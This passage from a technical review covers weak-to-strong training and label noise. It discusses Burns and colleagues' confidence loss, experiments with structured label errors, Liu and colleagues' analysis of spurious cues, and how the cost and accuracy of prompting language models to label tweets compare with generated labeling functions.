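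To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which is equivalent to training on a mixture of two targets:

(1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1.

The weight α starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the weak label for "an incredible mess" is positive, but the student gives it a 30% chance of being positive. With α at 0.75, the target is 25% instead of 100%, so the student can keep predicting negative. But if the student has already learned to associate the keyword with positive reviews and gives this one a 98% chance, the target stays at 100%. The method therefore depends on the student classifying more accurately than the labeler before it learns the labeler's errors.

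The confidence loss raised the median recovered share of the gap from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest labeler and the largest student. It also made students copy fewer of the labeler's mistakes, though it slightly reduced the performance of small students. Several other remedies, including dropout and training the student to give the same answer to paraphrases, brought no clear improvement in preliminary tests.

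### Equal error rates, different errors

Dong and colleagues found that a classifier detects random label errors much more easily than seed-word errors. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues report a similar experiment in which they flipped gold labels until the error rate matched the weak model's. In different versions, they flipped the labels of random texts, the longest texts, the shortest texts, the texts a strong model was least certain about, or the texts it classified correctly with the most confidence.

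The share of the gap recovered varied widely, even though the error rates were identical. With random errors, students often improved throughout training. When the errors were on the longest texts, students overfit to them much faster than to a real weak model's errors, probably because length is a simple rule.

Another experiment controlled how easily the student could copy its labeler. Both were linear classifiers on the same representation of science questions, but the labeler used only some of the features and the student used all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the labeler exactly, and it was only slightly more accurate than the labeler. When the researchers replaced the labeler's errors with random ones at the same rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random errors to the labeler's own, the student removed most of the random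 errors and was about as accurate as the labeler had been without them.

The most extreme test added a sentence stating the weak label to every text. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. This resembles training on keyword labels with the keywords left in, because a keyword such as "incredible" also reveals the weak label. Keywords are a less extreme case, since they also provide real evidence about the class.

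### Weak models that rely on a misleading cue

A weak model may itself have learned a shortcut. In the Waterbirds images, the background usually matches the type of bird, but in 5% of the training images it doesn't. Liu and colleagues study what a stronger student learns from a weak model trained on such data. Let *ℓ*, *u* and *t* be the minority's shares of the weak model's training data, the student's training data and the test data. If weak labels are plentiful and the two models represent the cue in unrelated ways, their regression analysis makes the student's gain proportional to

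(*p* − 1) + S × [(*t* − *ℓ*)² − (*u* − *ℓ*)²],

where *p* is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the weak model's representation of the cue, and S measures how clearly the cue separates the two groups in that representation.

The student does better than the weak model whenever *u* and *ℓ* are equal. But if the shares are 40% for the weak model, 10% for the student and 50% for the test, the gain is *p* − 1 − 0.08S, which is negative when S is more than 12.5(*p* − 1).

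The formula also implies that more balanced data can make the student worse. Suppose the minority makes up 5% of the weak model's data and half of the test data. The term with S adds 0.20S to the gain if the minority also makes up 5% of the student's data, but adds nothing if it makes up half. Experiments on four image datasets showed the same pattern, probably because the weak model is often wrong about the minority, so more minority images mean more wrong labels. In the film review data, adding many reviews like "an incredible mess" would likewise mostly add errors if the "incredible" rule labeled them.

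As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that gives less weight to labels to which the student assigns low probability. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the weak model was biased, the selection worked partly by dropping minority images, which removed many wrong labels without correcting them. They trained only the last layer of each image model. The method may be less effective for keyword labels, where selection by confidence often failed.

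In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a weak model's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure, but only 0.34 when they did. A few gold labels can help determine how much weight to give each of several weak models. With *m* weak models and *n* gold labels, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most proportional to (*m* − 1)/*n*, however many features the student has. This bound applies to linear students and squared error, and the experiments used only synthetic data.

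### Finding and deleting a model's errors

Errors from generated keyword rules are no harder to find than errors from handwritten ones, because the triggers are in the code. Errors from prompts or direct labeling are harder to find, because any part of the text may have influenced the answer. It is therefore unclear which words to delete, and deleting words at random did little for X-Class, whose labels also come from a pretrained model. Comparing several language models doesn't reliably reveal the errors either, as the nine judges show.

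A small gold sample can still expose a systematic error. Kurniawan and colleagues asked three language models which tweets contained information about computer security threats, using a prompt that required a specific, named threat. Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the relevant tweets in their own dataset but only 63% in an older one. The researchers suspect that the older dataset's annotators used a broader definition. Rewriting the prompt might fix this more easily than deleting words, but a classifier trained on the labels produced with the original prompt would probably learn the narrower definition.

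A language model's errors may be harder to remove, but they may also be harder for a classifier to learn. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less often with their labeler's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This protection is probably unreliable, because it almost disappeared when the student shared its labeler's features. A classifier built on the same pretrained model as its labeler might also lose most of it.

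### When prompting is enough

If a language model labels examples accurately and cheaply enough, labeling functions are unnecessary, and perhaps a separate classifier is too. Without any training examples, Llama-3.3-70B labeled 90.3% of 400 of the tweets correctly for 1.6 cents, or about 4 cents per thousand tweets. GPT-4.1-nano reached 89.8% at 2.5 cents per thousand. More recent models would probably do better.

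Kurniawan and colleagues trained four smaller models on Llama's labels. On a separate set of 400 tweets, these models were 90.7% to 91.8% accurate, not clearly better than Llama itself. Training on human labels gave 92.1% to 94.5% accuracy. With an equal number of labels, training on human labels gave F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than training on Llama's. Using all of Llama's labels narrowed the gap to 1.1 to 2.3 points. These scores may be somewhat inflated for every method because the researchers removed tweets on which the two human annotators disagreed.

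Generated labeling functions no longer have a clear cost advantage on short texts. Lam and colleagues report that EXPONA's use of GPT-4.1 costs between 0.5 and 13 cents per thousand examples. Having Llama label the tweets directly falls within that range, at about 4 cents per thousand, so labeling a million tweets would cost about $40. Li and colleagues report that *DALL* is at least as accurate as several alternatives, including direct labeling with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that model was already old in 2026.

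Labeling functions are still useful when they draw on information from outside the text, such as a database, or when long documents or very large volumes make prompting expensive. A small classifier can also be worth training to reduce the cost of each prediction, even if it is no more accurate than the language model. For an ordinary text classification task, it makes sense to test a prompt on a few hundred gold examples before writing rules. With 400 examples and an accuracy near 90%, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points.
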